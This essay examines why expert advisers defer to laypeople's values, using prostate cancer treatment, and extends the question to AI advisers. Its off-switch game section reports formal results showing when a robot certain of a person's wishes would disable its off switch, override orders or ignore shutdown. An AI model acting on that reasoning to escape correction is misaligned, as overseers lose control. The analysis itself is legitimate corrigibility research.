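# The division of labor between expert advisers, who know the facts, and laypeople, who know their own values

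## What experts and laypeople are each supposed to know

Doctors, lawyers, financial planners and other professional advisers usually know far more about a decision than the people they advise, yet they mostly let those people decide. The usual explanation is a division of labor. The expert knows the facts, meaning the options and the likely results of each. The layperson knows what they care about, which the expert doesn't. A good decision needs both kinds of knowledge, so the expert informs the layperson, who then chooses. Medical ethicists worked this idea out in detail between about 1970 and the early 1990s, and it has come up again now that AI systems also give expert advice.

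Suppose a 62-year-old man learns from a biopsy that he has low-risk prostate cancer, a small tumor that is confined to the gland and of a type that tends to grow slowly. A surgeon can remove the prostate, a radiation oncologist can irradiate it, or he can have regular blood tests and repeat biopsies and be treated only if the cancer starts to advance. Doctors call the third option active surveillance, and an older, less intensive form of it is called active monitoring.

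Good evidence on his choice comes from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men with localized prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiation. In *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) found that after a median of 15 years, about 3% of the men had died of the disease, whichever group they were in. The differences in deaths between the groups were small enough to be chance. Surgery and radiation halved the rate of metastasis, the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body. They also did lasting damage, which Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues tracked through yearly questionnaires in *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*.

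| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread (15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Wore pads for urinary leakage (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Had fecal leakage (year 12) | 6% | 6% | 12% |

These figures count each man in the group the trial assigned him to, whatever treatment he later had. By year 7, almost half of the monitoring group had had surgery or radiation, so some of the harm in the monitoring column is harm from treatment. The trial also began before modern MRI scans, and by later criteria about a third of the men had more than low-risk disease. Among the men whom one standard scoring system classes as low-risk, Hamdy and colleagues counted only 19 deaths from prostate cancer across all three groups,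 too few to tell whether the treatments differed in preventing them.

The medical profession is not neutral either. In its guideline *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (2022, amended 2026), the American Urological Association tells clinicians to recommend active surveillance as the preferred option for low-risk disease. But it also tells them to bring the patient's preferences into the decision, and its newsletter, AUANews, describes the choice of management as "preference sensitive". Surveillance makes sense as a default, though a man who accepts it takes on a somewhat higher chance of spread in exchange for putting off the side effects of treatment, perhaps for good. If another man refuses surveillance because he couldn't stand to live with an untreated cancer, he doesn't seem to have made a medical mistake.

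### Facts, values and deference

The urologist is the *adviser*, who has expert knowledge of the options and their consequences. An AI system could fill the same role. The patient is the *lay decision-maker*, who lacks that expertise but whose life the decision concerns. The adviser brings the diagnosis, the list of options and the probabilities, adjusted as far as possible to this man's age and health. The patient brings how much he minds each outcome: whether wearing a pad every day would be a nuisance or a humiliation, whether sex still matters much to him, and how well he would sleep between blood tests. Donovan and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for how big a difference had to be before it counted, so that patients and clinicians could judge that for themselves.

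A *fact*, for present purposes, is anything about the diagnosis, the options or their consequences that evidence could in principle settle. *Values* are what a person cares about and how they weigh those things against each other. The philosopher Daniel Groll has a case that shows where the line is supposed to run. Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, imagines a man with a gangrenous toe who could die unless a surgeon amputates it, and who refuses. Perhaps he refuses because he thinks the operation won't work. Then he and his doctor want the same thing and disagree about how to get it, and the doctor can point to studies that show he is wrong. But perhaps he accepts everything the doctor says about gangrene and would simply rather die with ten toes than live with nine. No study could refute that, because the dispute is now about what he should be aiming for. (Whether experts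 can really report the facts without bringing in values of their own is another matter, and a contested one.)

A *preference* is a ranking of particular options, such as surgery over monitoring. It is easy to confuse with a value, but it depends on what a person believes as well as on what they care about. Suppose the man with prostate cancer wants to live to see his grandchildren grow up and to stay continent, but asks for surgery because he thinks "monitoring" means doctors will ignore the tumor until it kills him. His preference is real, but it expresses his values badly because he misunderstands monitoring. Once he hears the survival figures, he may well switch to monitoring without any change in his values.

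*Deference* is the term that needs the most care, because it normally describes a layperson deferring to an expert, as the patient does when he takes the urologist's word for the odds. Here it means that the adviser yields to the layperson's decision even when the adviser thinks it mistaken. If the urologist favors surveillance and the patient chooses it, they agree, and the urologist has not deferred. The urologist defers when the patient, fully informed, asks for surgery that the urologist thinks he will regret, and the urologist accepts that the choice is the patient's. The urologist can still argue with him first. Groll takes it as common ground that clinicians must defer in this sense to competent patients, even when the patient's choice is not the best one for him, but the reason they must do so still needs explaining.

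### Where the division came from

The sociologist Eliot Freidson gave an early version of this view in *Profession of Medicine* (1970), where he argued that professionals in a free society should supply technical information and leave people to decide by their own values. He was worried largely about power. One reviewer wrote that he wondered whether expertise was becoming "a mask for privilege and power", and the book's closing chapters discuss the limits of professional knowledge together with the limits of professional autonomy.

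In *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age* (1972), the ethicist Robert Veatch described a mistake he called the *generalization of expertise*, in which experts in the technical side of a subject come to treat themselves, and get others to treat them, as experts in the value choices that go with it. He gave the example of a physician counseling a pregnant woman who has taken thalidomide, a sedative that causes severe birth defects. The physician tells her that the odds are against a normal baby and that, "speaking as a physician", she shouldn't take the risk. Whether to run the risk, unlike the odds, is not a medical matter, and Veatch asked what in medical training lets someone pronounce on it as a physician rather than as a friend or a priest. According to an article in *Health Progress*, a Catholic health care journal, this may be his most significant contribution to medical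 ethics. A urologist who says "speaking as your doctor, I'd have it out" makes the same mistake, unless the patient has already explained what he wants from treatment.

Veatch later went further, arguing that doctors have no special skill even in trading one medical good against another, such as a longer life against less pain, and so can seldom claim to know what is best for a patient. Groll thinks this is too skeptical. Once a patient has settled on a goal, the doctor very often does know the best way to reach it. Doctors can also lack professional expertise about goals without being ignorant about them. A doctor who thinks it foolish to die for the sake of a toe is probably right, but knows this as any sensible person might, rather than through medicine. Groll's correction seems fair. A urologist may have a sound opinion that a patient is too frightened of incontinence, but that opinion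 carries no medical authority. In practice, a patient who hears it from a doctor in a clinic will probably assume that it does.

By about 1990 the division of labor had become a common ideal in medical ethics. As the philosopher Dan Brock (1993) summarized it in *The ideal of shared decision making between physicians and patients*, the physician should provide the facts about the diagnosis and about what will probably happen with each treatment and with none. The patient should provide the values, "his or her own conception of the good", and use them to pick the best alternative. Brock thought this would produce sound decisions most of the time, but he found it too simple as an ideal, in part because it assumes that physicians can and should provide the facts in a value-neutral form.

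A year before that version of Brock's essay came out, two physicians, Emanuel and Emanuel, named the same arrangement the *informative model*. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* describes it as one of several ideals a doctor might follow. The physician gives the patient all the relevant information, the patient selects a treatment, and the physician carries it out. In the paper's example, a 43-year-old woman has early breast cancer. Her informative physician explains the surgical options, the survival rates and the conflicting studies on chemotherapy, and mentions a clinical trial she could join, but doesn't recommend anything. A urologist following this model would give the man with prostate cancer the table above and wait for his decision.

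The informative model assumes that the patient's values are "well defined and known", as Emanuel and Emanuel put it, and that he lacks only facts. The physician then has no need to understand the patient's values, let alone judge them, because the patient will apply them himself. They think this assumption is false, because people are often unsure what they want and can reflect on their desires and change them. On their *interpretive* model, the physician therefore helps the patient work out what his values are. On the *deliberative* model, which they prefer, the physician also argues for some health-related values over others, but the patient still has the last word. The patient loses the last word only on the *paternalistic* model, in which the physician decides what is best and steers him toward it. Emanuel and Emanuel thought the informative model had nonetheless become dominant in bioethics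 and legal standards, and that their scheme might also fit lawyers and their clients. So two of the clearest statements of the division of labor come from writers who thought it inadequate, which is some reason not to treat it as settled.

### The same division with an AI as the adviser

In July 2026 two physicians, James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel, applied the old division of labor to AI. Weinstein, the lead author, is a surgeon who heads the Health Futures group at Microsoft, which develops AI, so he has a professional stake in how people see medical AI. Gurel studies AI and patient decision-making at the University of Texas at Arlington. In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Weinstein, 2026), they grant that AI may know more medicine than any physician, but argue that it knows far less about any patient because it does not know the patient's goals, fears, obligations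 or tolerance for risk. One of their examples is low-risk prostate cancer, where the medical differences between the options are often small or uncertain and the fit with the patient's goals matters most.

They also describe a retired teacher who came to them frightened after an AI symptom checker flagged a heart rhythm abnormality and favored an invasive procedure. Talking with the teacher, they learned that he or she mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those aims better. They think the AI made no medical error but "just didn't know what mattered" to the teacher.

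Weinstein and Gurel write that AI systems can calculate probabilities but "cannot determine what those probabilities mean to a particular person". "Determine" could mean *find out*, which makes this a claim about what AI systems can learn, or *settle*, which makes it a claim about who has the authority to say what matters in someone's life. These claims need different support, and the teacher's story supports only the first. The symptom checker did not know about the grandchildren, presumably because nobody had told it, and the doctors found out by asking. An AI system that asked the same question, or had access to ten years of the teacher's messages, might have found out too. Nothing in the case shows that an AI system never could, despite the "ever" in the title.

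When the adviser was always a human professional, this gap hardly mattered. A urologist who sees a patient for twenty minutes will not come to know the patient's values better than the patient does, so Veatch and Brock could treat the adviser's ignorance as more or less permanent. But how much an AI adviser knows about a person's values is an empirical question about a particular system at a particular time, and developers can work on improving that knowledge. If the only reason to leave the choice with the man who has prostate cancer is that he knows what he cares about and his adviser does not, that reason weakens as the adviser comes to understand him better.

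## The argument from divided knowledge and what it leaves unstated

How far that reason weakens depends on how exactly the argument runs, and writers who rely on it seldom set it out in full. For the man with prostate cancer and his urologist, it goes like this:

1. A good decision needs knowledge of the facts and knowledge of the patient's values.
2. The adviser knows the facts better than the patient does.
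3. The patient knows his own values better than the adviser does.
4. So the patient should decide.

This is the *argument from divided knowledge*. Its premises look plausible, at least for a human adviser, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. If each party has one of the two kinds of knowledge the decision requires, that doesn't explain why the one who knows the values should decide. The patient could instead tell the urologist what matters to him and let the urologist pick the treatment, which would also combine the two kinds of knowledge.

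### Two missing premises

Gafni, Charles and Whelan (1998), in *The physician-patient encounter*, compared these two arrangements in economists' terms. In one, the patient hands over the decision to the doctor, who acts as a "perfect agent" by finding out what the patient prefers and choosing accordingly. In the other, which closely resembles Emanuel and Emanuel's informative model, the doctor passes on the medical knowledge and the patient chooses. Gafni and colleagues argued that in theory both lead to the same outcome, because once one person has all the relevant knowledge, the choice is the same whichever person that is.

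They still preferred to leave the decision with the patient. They argued that passing medical information to patients, though not easy, is easier than conveying each patient's preferences to a doctor at every consultation. Their example was a woman with early breast cancer who has to choose whether to have chemotherapy. Much of what she needs to know is the same for every woman in her position, so somebody can write it down once and reuse it, but her doctor would have to discover her preferences from scratch. They also expected that contracts motivating doctors to inform patients would be easier to design than contracts motivating them to find out what patients want.

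So the argument needs a *transfer premise*, that it is easier to give the lay decision-maker the facts than to give the adviser the values. It also needs a *best-decider premise*, that whoever would make the best decision should make it. Without the second premise, showing that the patient would choose better than the urologist does not show that the patient should make the choice.

Whether the transfer premise holds depends on the tools people have. In 1998 the comparison was between giving patients information and getting doctors to learn, in a short appointment, what a stranger cares about. AI could make both transfers easier. A system that can answer questions for three hours in the patient's own language should get more of the facts across than a rushed consultation does, and the conversation would also reveal a good deal about the patient. Which transfer improves faster is an empirical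 question, and the answer may differ between choosing a cancer treatment and choosing a pension.

The best-decider premise is a moral claim, and anyone who uses it has to accept it in both directions. If the patient may overrule the urologist because he would choose better, then an AI system that would choose better than the patient has the same claim against him. To resist that, we would need some other reason for leaving the choice with him. (Whether better judgment gives anyone authority over another person's life is a separate question.)

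AI assistants already make this argument to their users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, lists "I can offer perspectives, but you know your situation best" among the things an assistant might say to preserve a user's authority over a decision. An assistant that says this is giving premise 3 as the reason for the conclusion.

Assistants' behavior mostly fits this division of labor too. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 scenarios in which a user faces a choice that depends on values, and counted an answer as directive if it told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. When the assistant's stored memory about the user was neutral, at most 3% of answers were directive. Directive answers were more common when the memory contained cues to be brief, and most common when the researchers planted a preference in it. So an assistant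 with a record of what the user supposedly prefers is more likely to recommend an option without laying out the trade-off, and the user doesn't see why, because the record is in the assistant's memory. The planted preference, whether or not it is accurate, takes the place of the user's knowledge of their own values.

### A worked example

Here, a decision counts as right only if the person or system making it is right about both the facts and the patient's values. If being right about one is independent of being right about the other, the chance of a right decision is the product of the two chances.

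Suppose the patient has a 0.80 chance of being right about the facts and a 0.90 chance of being right about his own values. His chance of deciding correctly is then 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. His urologist has a 0.95 chance of being right about the facts but only a 0.68 chance of being right about the patient's values, so her chance of deciding correctly is 0.95 × 0.68 = 0.646. The patient is therefore more likely to decide correctly, as the argument concludes.

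An AI system that was as accurate on the facts as the urologist, at 0.95, would outscore the patient's 0.72 if its accuracy on his values were above about 0.76. With an accuracy of 0.80 on his values, its overall score would be 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The patient would still know his values better than the system does, by 0.90 to 0.80, so premises 1 to 3 would all be true. But if we accept the best-decider premise, the AI system should choose.

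In the argument from divided knowledge, an AI adviser doesn't have to know a patient's values better than the patient does, though people tend to ask whether an AI could ever know someone that well. The adviser only has to be proportionally less far behind on values than the patient is on facts. If *f* is accuracy on facts and *v* is accuracy on values, the adviser is better placed to decide when *v*(adviser) ÷ *v*(patient) is greater than *f*(patient) ÷ *f*(adviser).

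The threshold rises as the patient understands the facts better. In the table, his accuracy on his own values stays at 0.90 and the AI system's accuracy on the facts stays at 0.95.

| Patient's accuracy on the facts | Patient's chance of a right decision | Accuracy on his values that the AI must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
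| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.90 |

In the bottom row, the facts have been explained so well that the patient is as reliable about them as the experts are. The AI system has to know him better than he knows himself only in that case. In the top two rows, even the human urologist, at 0.646, would choose better than the patient does. So the argument always depended on doctors explaining the facts reasonably well, and it favored the doctor where they explained them badly.

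The urologist could also close the gap by asking the patient about his values. If a long talk raised the urologist's accuracy on those values from 0.68 to 0.80, the urologist would score 0.76 and overtake a patient whose accuracy on the facts was still only 0.80. Gafni and colleagues' equivalence holds in this example. The urologist would score 0.855 if the patient could convey his values completely, and the patient would score the same if the urologist could convey the facts completely.

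The same arithmetic suggests a better use for an AI system that has a 0.80 chance of being right about the patient's values. If the system decides for him, the chance of a right decision is 0.76. If it can explain the facts fully and then leave him to choose, the chance is 0.855. Full explanation is better than deciding for him as long as he knows his values better than the system does. This is probably the best defense of the old division of labor on its own terms, though it only works where the facts can be explained. A patient who is in pain or has to decide by tomorrow morning may never understand the facts well enough for the bottom row to apply.

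### What the multiplication leaves out

The calculation is crude because it counts a decision as wrong whenever either input is wrong, although errors can cancel. A man might underestimate how often surgery causes leakage, overestimate how much leakage would bother him, and still choose the treatment that suits him. With only three options, he might also choose the right one by luck. Such luck raises everyone's score, but it doesn't change the AI system's threshold as long as everyone who gets an input wrong is equally likely to be lucky. The threshold does change if one party's errors cancel more often than the other's.

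The calculation also treats all wrong decisions as equally bad. Suppose the AI system is right 76% of the time and the patient 72%, but each of its mistakes causes ten units of regret and each of his causes five. Its decisions then cause 2.4 units of regret on average and his cause 1.4, so he makes better decisions overall even though he is wrong more often. Something like this could well happen, because a patient is unlikely to overlook the thing he cares about most. A *value model*, meaning an AI system's representation of one person's values that it uses to predict or recommend choices for him, might miss that thing as easily as it misses a trivial one.

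Multiplying 0.80 by 0.90 also assumes that how well the man understands the facts is independent of how clear he is about his values, but fear might impair both at once. He is right about both 80% of the time if his mistakes overlap as much as possible, and 70% of the time if they never overlap. Overlap helps him because two mistakes in the same decision spoil only one decision. The amount of overlap alone can put the AI system's threshold anywhere between 0.74 and 0.84. His mistakes may also coincide with the system's. A value model that learned his values from what he says about himself will tend to repeat his errors about himself, which makes it a poor check on them.

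A deeper assumption is that the man has settled values before he chooses, so that he or anyone else can be right or wrong about them. These figures are also invented, and the accuracy of real surrogates and AI systems has to be measured. Even with all these corrections, the premises can all be true while the adviser is still the better decider.

### Machines that defer to people

Computer scientists have studied much the same structure to learn when a machine will let a person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot whose only goal is to do well by a person. The robot has a plan that would be worth some amount *U* to the person, and *U* may be negative. The person knows *U*, while the robot has only an estimate of it. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the plan and wait for the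 person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of its other two options:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's estimate, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth *U*. A perfectly rational person allows every good plan and stops every bad one, so waiting filters out the bad plans without losing any good ones. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

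Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose Rob knows her better and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, and it would vanish if Rob knew exactly what the hotel was worth to her.

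If the person is perfectly rational, asking her never does harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the person make mistakes. They showed that when the robot is certain of what she wants, asking her is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler's opinion carries almost no information, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

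For intermediate cases they derived a formula, on the assumption that the robot's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

The term π′(*U*) measures how much more likely the person is to allow a plan as it gets better for her, which is how informative her choice is. Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting when its uncertainty, weighted by how informative her choice is, outweighs what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found the same need for uncertainty under several other models of imperfect rationality. A robot that is certain what an imperfectly rational person wants has a reason to disable its switch.

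These two conditions closely resemble premise 3. The robot defers because it doesn't know the person's values and her choice reveals them. The game also includes the best-decider premise, because the robot and the person share a single payoff and the robot does whatever raises it. She has no right to the decision in the game. Her answer is evidence, and it becomes less useful as the robot learns about her in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that the person's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants in their game, and that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

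Designers could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a person who gives a series of orders, some of them mistaken. One robot obeys every order. Another uses the orders to estimate what the person values, then does what is best on that estimate. They proved that the second robot, if it does this optimally, never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better whenever the person is not perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right. It eventually gains more by disobeying a more erratic person, but it also learns more slowly from her.

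The proof assumes that the robot has the right list of things the person might care about. In the simulations, a robot with extra items on its list still outperformed the obedient one. A robot with missing items sometimes did worse, because it mistook orders it couldn't make sense of for errors and overrode them. The retired teacher's symptom checker had a similar gap. Its value model had no place for visits to grandchildren, so a refusal of the invasive procedure would look like an error.

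*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives an example of how much harm a faulty model can do. In one of its games, there is a 5% chance that a programming error leads the robot to ignore a recommendation to shut down, causing a loss of 50. This risk lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 from the game, the person would be better off without the robot.

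Milli and colleagues suggested a safeguard in which the robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how often its own method of inferring values would have led it to the same action. If that method would often have led to a different action, the robot is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

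### Asking, deferring and splitting the knowledge

Neth found a further gap, which shows how little deference these models support. In the earlier example, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. If there is a small chance, ε, that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants, because Rob mishears her or she is fooling herself, the value of asking and then doing as she says drops from 40.5 to 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, that is less than the 40 from booking without asking, so Rob stops deferring. However small the error rate, as long as it is above zero, Rob will stop deferring if he is confident enough that booking is right.

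Neth's explanation is that deferring differs from learning. Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely, but would lose something by being bound by it. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel even after she said no, because there would still be about a 16% chance that she wants it, and much more is at stake if she does than if she doesn't.

The arithmetic implies that Rob never has a reason to defer in the sense that matters here, which is to yield to a decision that Rob still thinks is mistaken. Rob stops deferring at 1.2%, which is also the point at which Rob would start to think her "no" mistaken. Below that, a "no" convinces Rob that the hotel is a bad idea, and Rob goes along with her because Rob now agrees. The urologist who accepts a well-informed patient's regrettable choice does defer in this sense, and this kind of model can't justify that.

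The original off-switch game also leaves out the other half of the argument, since the person in it knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, divided the knowledge between them. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is the older or the newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely. These are the payoffs if the code runs:

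| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the person's decision, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking, since that code can do little harm, and consults her only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational and the assistant's only goal is her good, the best policy has the assistant make some decisions without her.

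Garber and colleagues also proved a general result that bears directly on the transfer premise, which is that a party who knows everything relevant that the other knows can decide alone without any loss. So the AI system can always defer to the person if it can tell her everything it has observed, and it never needs to defer if she can tell it everything she has observed. Gafni and colleagues had reached much the same equivalence for doctors and patients 26 years earlier. When communication is perfect in both directions, what each party knows gives no reason to prefer either one as the decider.

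The effect of partial communication is less predictable. In a variant of the file example, the person at first sees only the first digit of her version number, and the best policy is for the assistant always to consult her. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is to consult her less often, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Better information lets the pair divide the decisions more precisely, which can leave her with fewer of them. So if people care only about the result, a patient who understands more of the facts won't necessarily get to make more of the choices.

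Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes the situation closest to the one in the urologist's office. The human knows her values, the AI knows the likely consequences of its proposal, and "Neither player holds both pieces." In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator on the floor can't see. By her values, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%, so she values the plan at 49 and would let it go ahead. The robot could stop and ask, which would reduce the value by 100, but if she treats the question as routine, she will approve the plan anyway. Since asking would then gain nothing, the robot goes ahead without asking and the shelf comes down.

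If she knows that the robot asks only when something is wrong, its question is enough for her to stop the grab, and she never has to learn anything about shelf brackets. That arrangement is worth 96 more on average than letting the robot always go ahead, even after allowing for the cost of asking and the robot's uncertainty about how much she minds an accident. The transfer premise may therefore be easier to satisfy than it looks, since an adviser can hand over a fact without the full explanation behind it, as a urologist does when quoting the odds of incontinence. But the operator has to be able to trust that the robot asks because of the shelf, and that it hasn't already decided for her how much risk is too much.

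## Whether an expert can report facts without judging values

In the worked example, the urologist had a 0.95 chance of being right about the facts and a separate score for her knowledge of the patient's values. This separation is built into the argument, which assumes that she can gather, select and report the facts without first judging what matters in his life. Brock doubted this assumption, and philosophers of science have argued over a version of it since the 1950s.

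### How bad each mistake would be

Evidence never makes a scientific claim completely certain, so a scientist who accepts a claim has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question. Rudner (1953) therefore concluded in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. He compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would want much stronger evidence about the drug, because people could die if the claim is false. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

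The man with prostate cancer faced inductive risk before he had a diagnosis. A blood test had shown a raised level of PSA, a protein that the prostate makes, and his urologist had to advise him whether to have a biopsy. Only a small proportion of men with a raised PSA have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment, and a biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis. Suppose a prediction model put his risk of high-grade cancer at 15%. If the urologist told him he needed a biopsy, she had decided that a 15% risk was high enough to justify the pain and the chance of sepsis.

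We can work out what "high enough" implies. Let *p* be his risk, *M* the harm of missing a high-grade cancer and *B* the harm of a biopsy that doesn't find one. A biopsy is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so the odds of cancer, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), equal *B* ÷ *M*. A doctor who uses a threshold of 10% is therefore treating a missed high-grade cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*). *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same reasoning to a patient. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

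| Threshold for a biopsy | How many times worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy | Advice to a man whose risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | Biopsy |
| 10% | 9 | Biopsy |
| 20% | 4 | No biopsy |
| 30% | 2.3 | No biopsy |

His risk is the same in every row, and only the judgment about harm changes the advice. Vickers and colleagues call this judgment "preference", meaning how doctors value the outcomes for a given patient, often after talking with him. They expect a low threshold for a father of school-age children who is worried about cancer, and a higher one for a man who dislikes invasive procedures. But they consider it unreasonable for anyone to require a risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings*, evaluated their prediction model at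 thresholds from 20% to 30%, at or above that limit. More data on the model's accuracy wouldn't settle which thresholds are reasonable, because that depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a biopsy.

### Reporting only the probability

The urologist could avoid choosing a threshold by telling the man that his risk is 15% and letting him decide. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, recommended this approach, which is essentially the informative model, to scientists in general. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both of them, because a mistake would be worse for the child. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should tell them both the probability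 that the batch contains active virus and let each decide how much risk to take.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports that the risk is 15% is also accepting a claim on incomplete evidence, and so still has to decide whether the evidence for that claim is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept claims about probabilities than any other claims, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious to his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

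A bare probability can do harm. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a faulty model divides every man's risk by ten. It still ranks the men in the right order, so it does just as well on a standard measure of accuracy, but a man whose real risk is 40% is told it is 4% and refuses a biopsy. Somebody has to decide how thoroughly to check for such faults before patients see the numbers, and that decision depends on how much harm a wrong number would do.

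Researchers also make value judgments before they have any number to report. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, a review of this debate, points out that research involves uncertain intermediate decisions that are too numerous and complex to pass on to whoever uses the result. In building a model of prostate cancer risk, for example, researchers must decide which cancers to count. Zhang and colleagues predict "clinically significant" cancer, which they define by its grade under the microscope. *Evaluating the performance of existing tools to predict clinically significant prostate cancer* uses the same cutoff but notes that there is not yet an international consensus on the exact definition. A broader definition would give the same man a higher risk, and choosing a definition partly means judging which cancers are worth finding.

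Brown adds that caution makes advice less useful. A urologist who puts the risk "somewhere between 2% and 60%" is almost certainly right but has hardly helped. Even researchers who favor reporting probabilities may want something simpler. The urine test in *Clinical Validation of MyProstateScore 2.0 Testing Using First-Catch, Non-DRE Urine* gives each man a percentage risk to support individual decisions. Its developers also added a cutoff because doctors want one, and they chose it by weighing unnecessary scans and biopsies against missed cancers.

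Philosophers still disagree about whether Jeffrey's reply to Rudner succeeds. Brown thinks it fails, while *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* maintains that Rudner's defenders have not refuted it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but thinks that, for practical reasons, advisers to policymakers must still make value judgments.

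When the urologist reports the 15% figure, she lets the patient make the biggest judgment, which is where to set the threshold for a biopsy. How much her remaining judgments matter depends on him. Suppose the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. A man who would want a biopsy at 5% doesn't need a better estimate, and neither does a man who would refuse a biopsy below 40%. A man whose threshold is 15% does need a better estimate, and perhaps another test. So she needs to know something about a patient's values to decide how precise to be.

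### Which options and outcomes a patient hears about

A patient can weigh only the options he knows about, and British law largely lets doctors decide which ones to mention. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Neil McCulloch, who was admitted to a Scottish hospital twice with chest pains and died the day after his second discharge. His cardiologist had not told him about anti-inflammatory drugs, because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and she had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. His family argued that she should have mentioned them. The court acknowledged that some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but unanimously found that she had not been negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her.

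The judges imagined a patient with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible doctors would support. If his doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion agrees, she has to explain those four but not the other six. She may not narrow the list to the treatments she personally prefers. The family's lawyers objected that assessing "clinical suitability" involves a value judgment the patient may disagree with. The judges treated the assessment as a matter of professional skill. They worried that doctors would otherwise have to describe treatments they thought inappropriate and would bombard patients with information. *Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the case, finds the ruling inconsistent with *Montgomery*, the court's earlier decision on what patients must be told.

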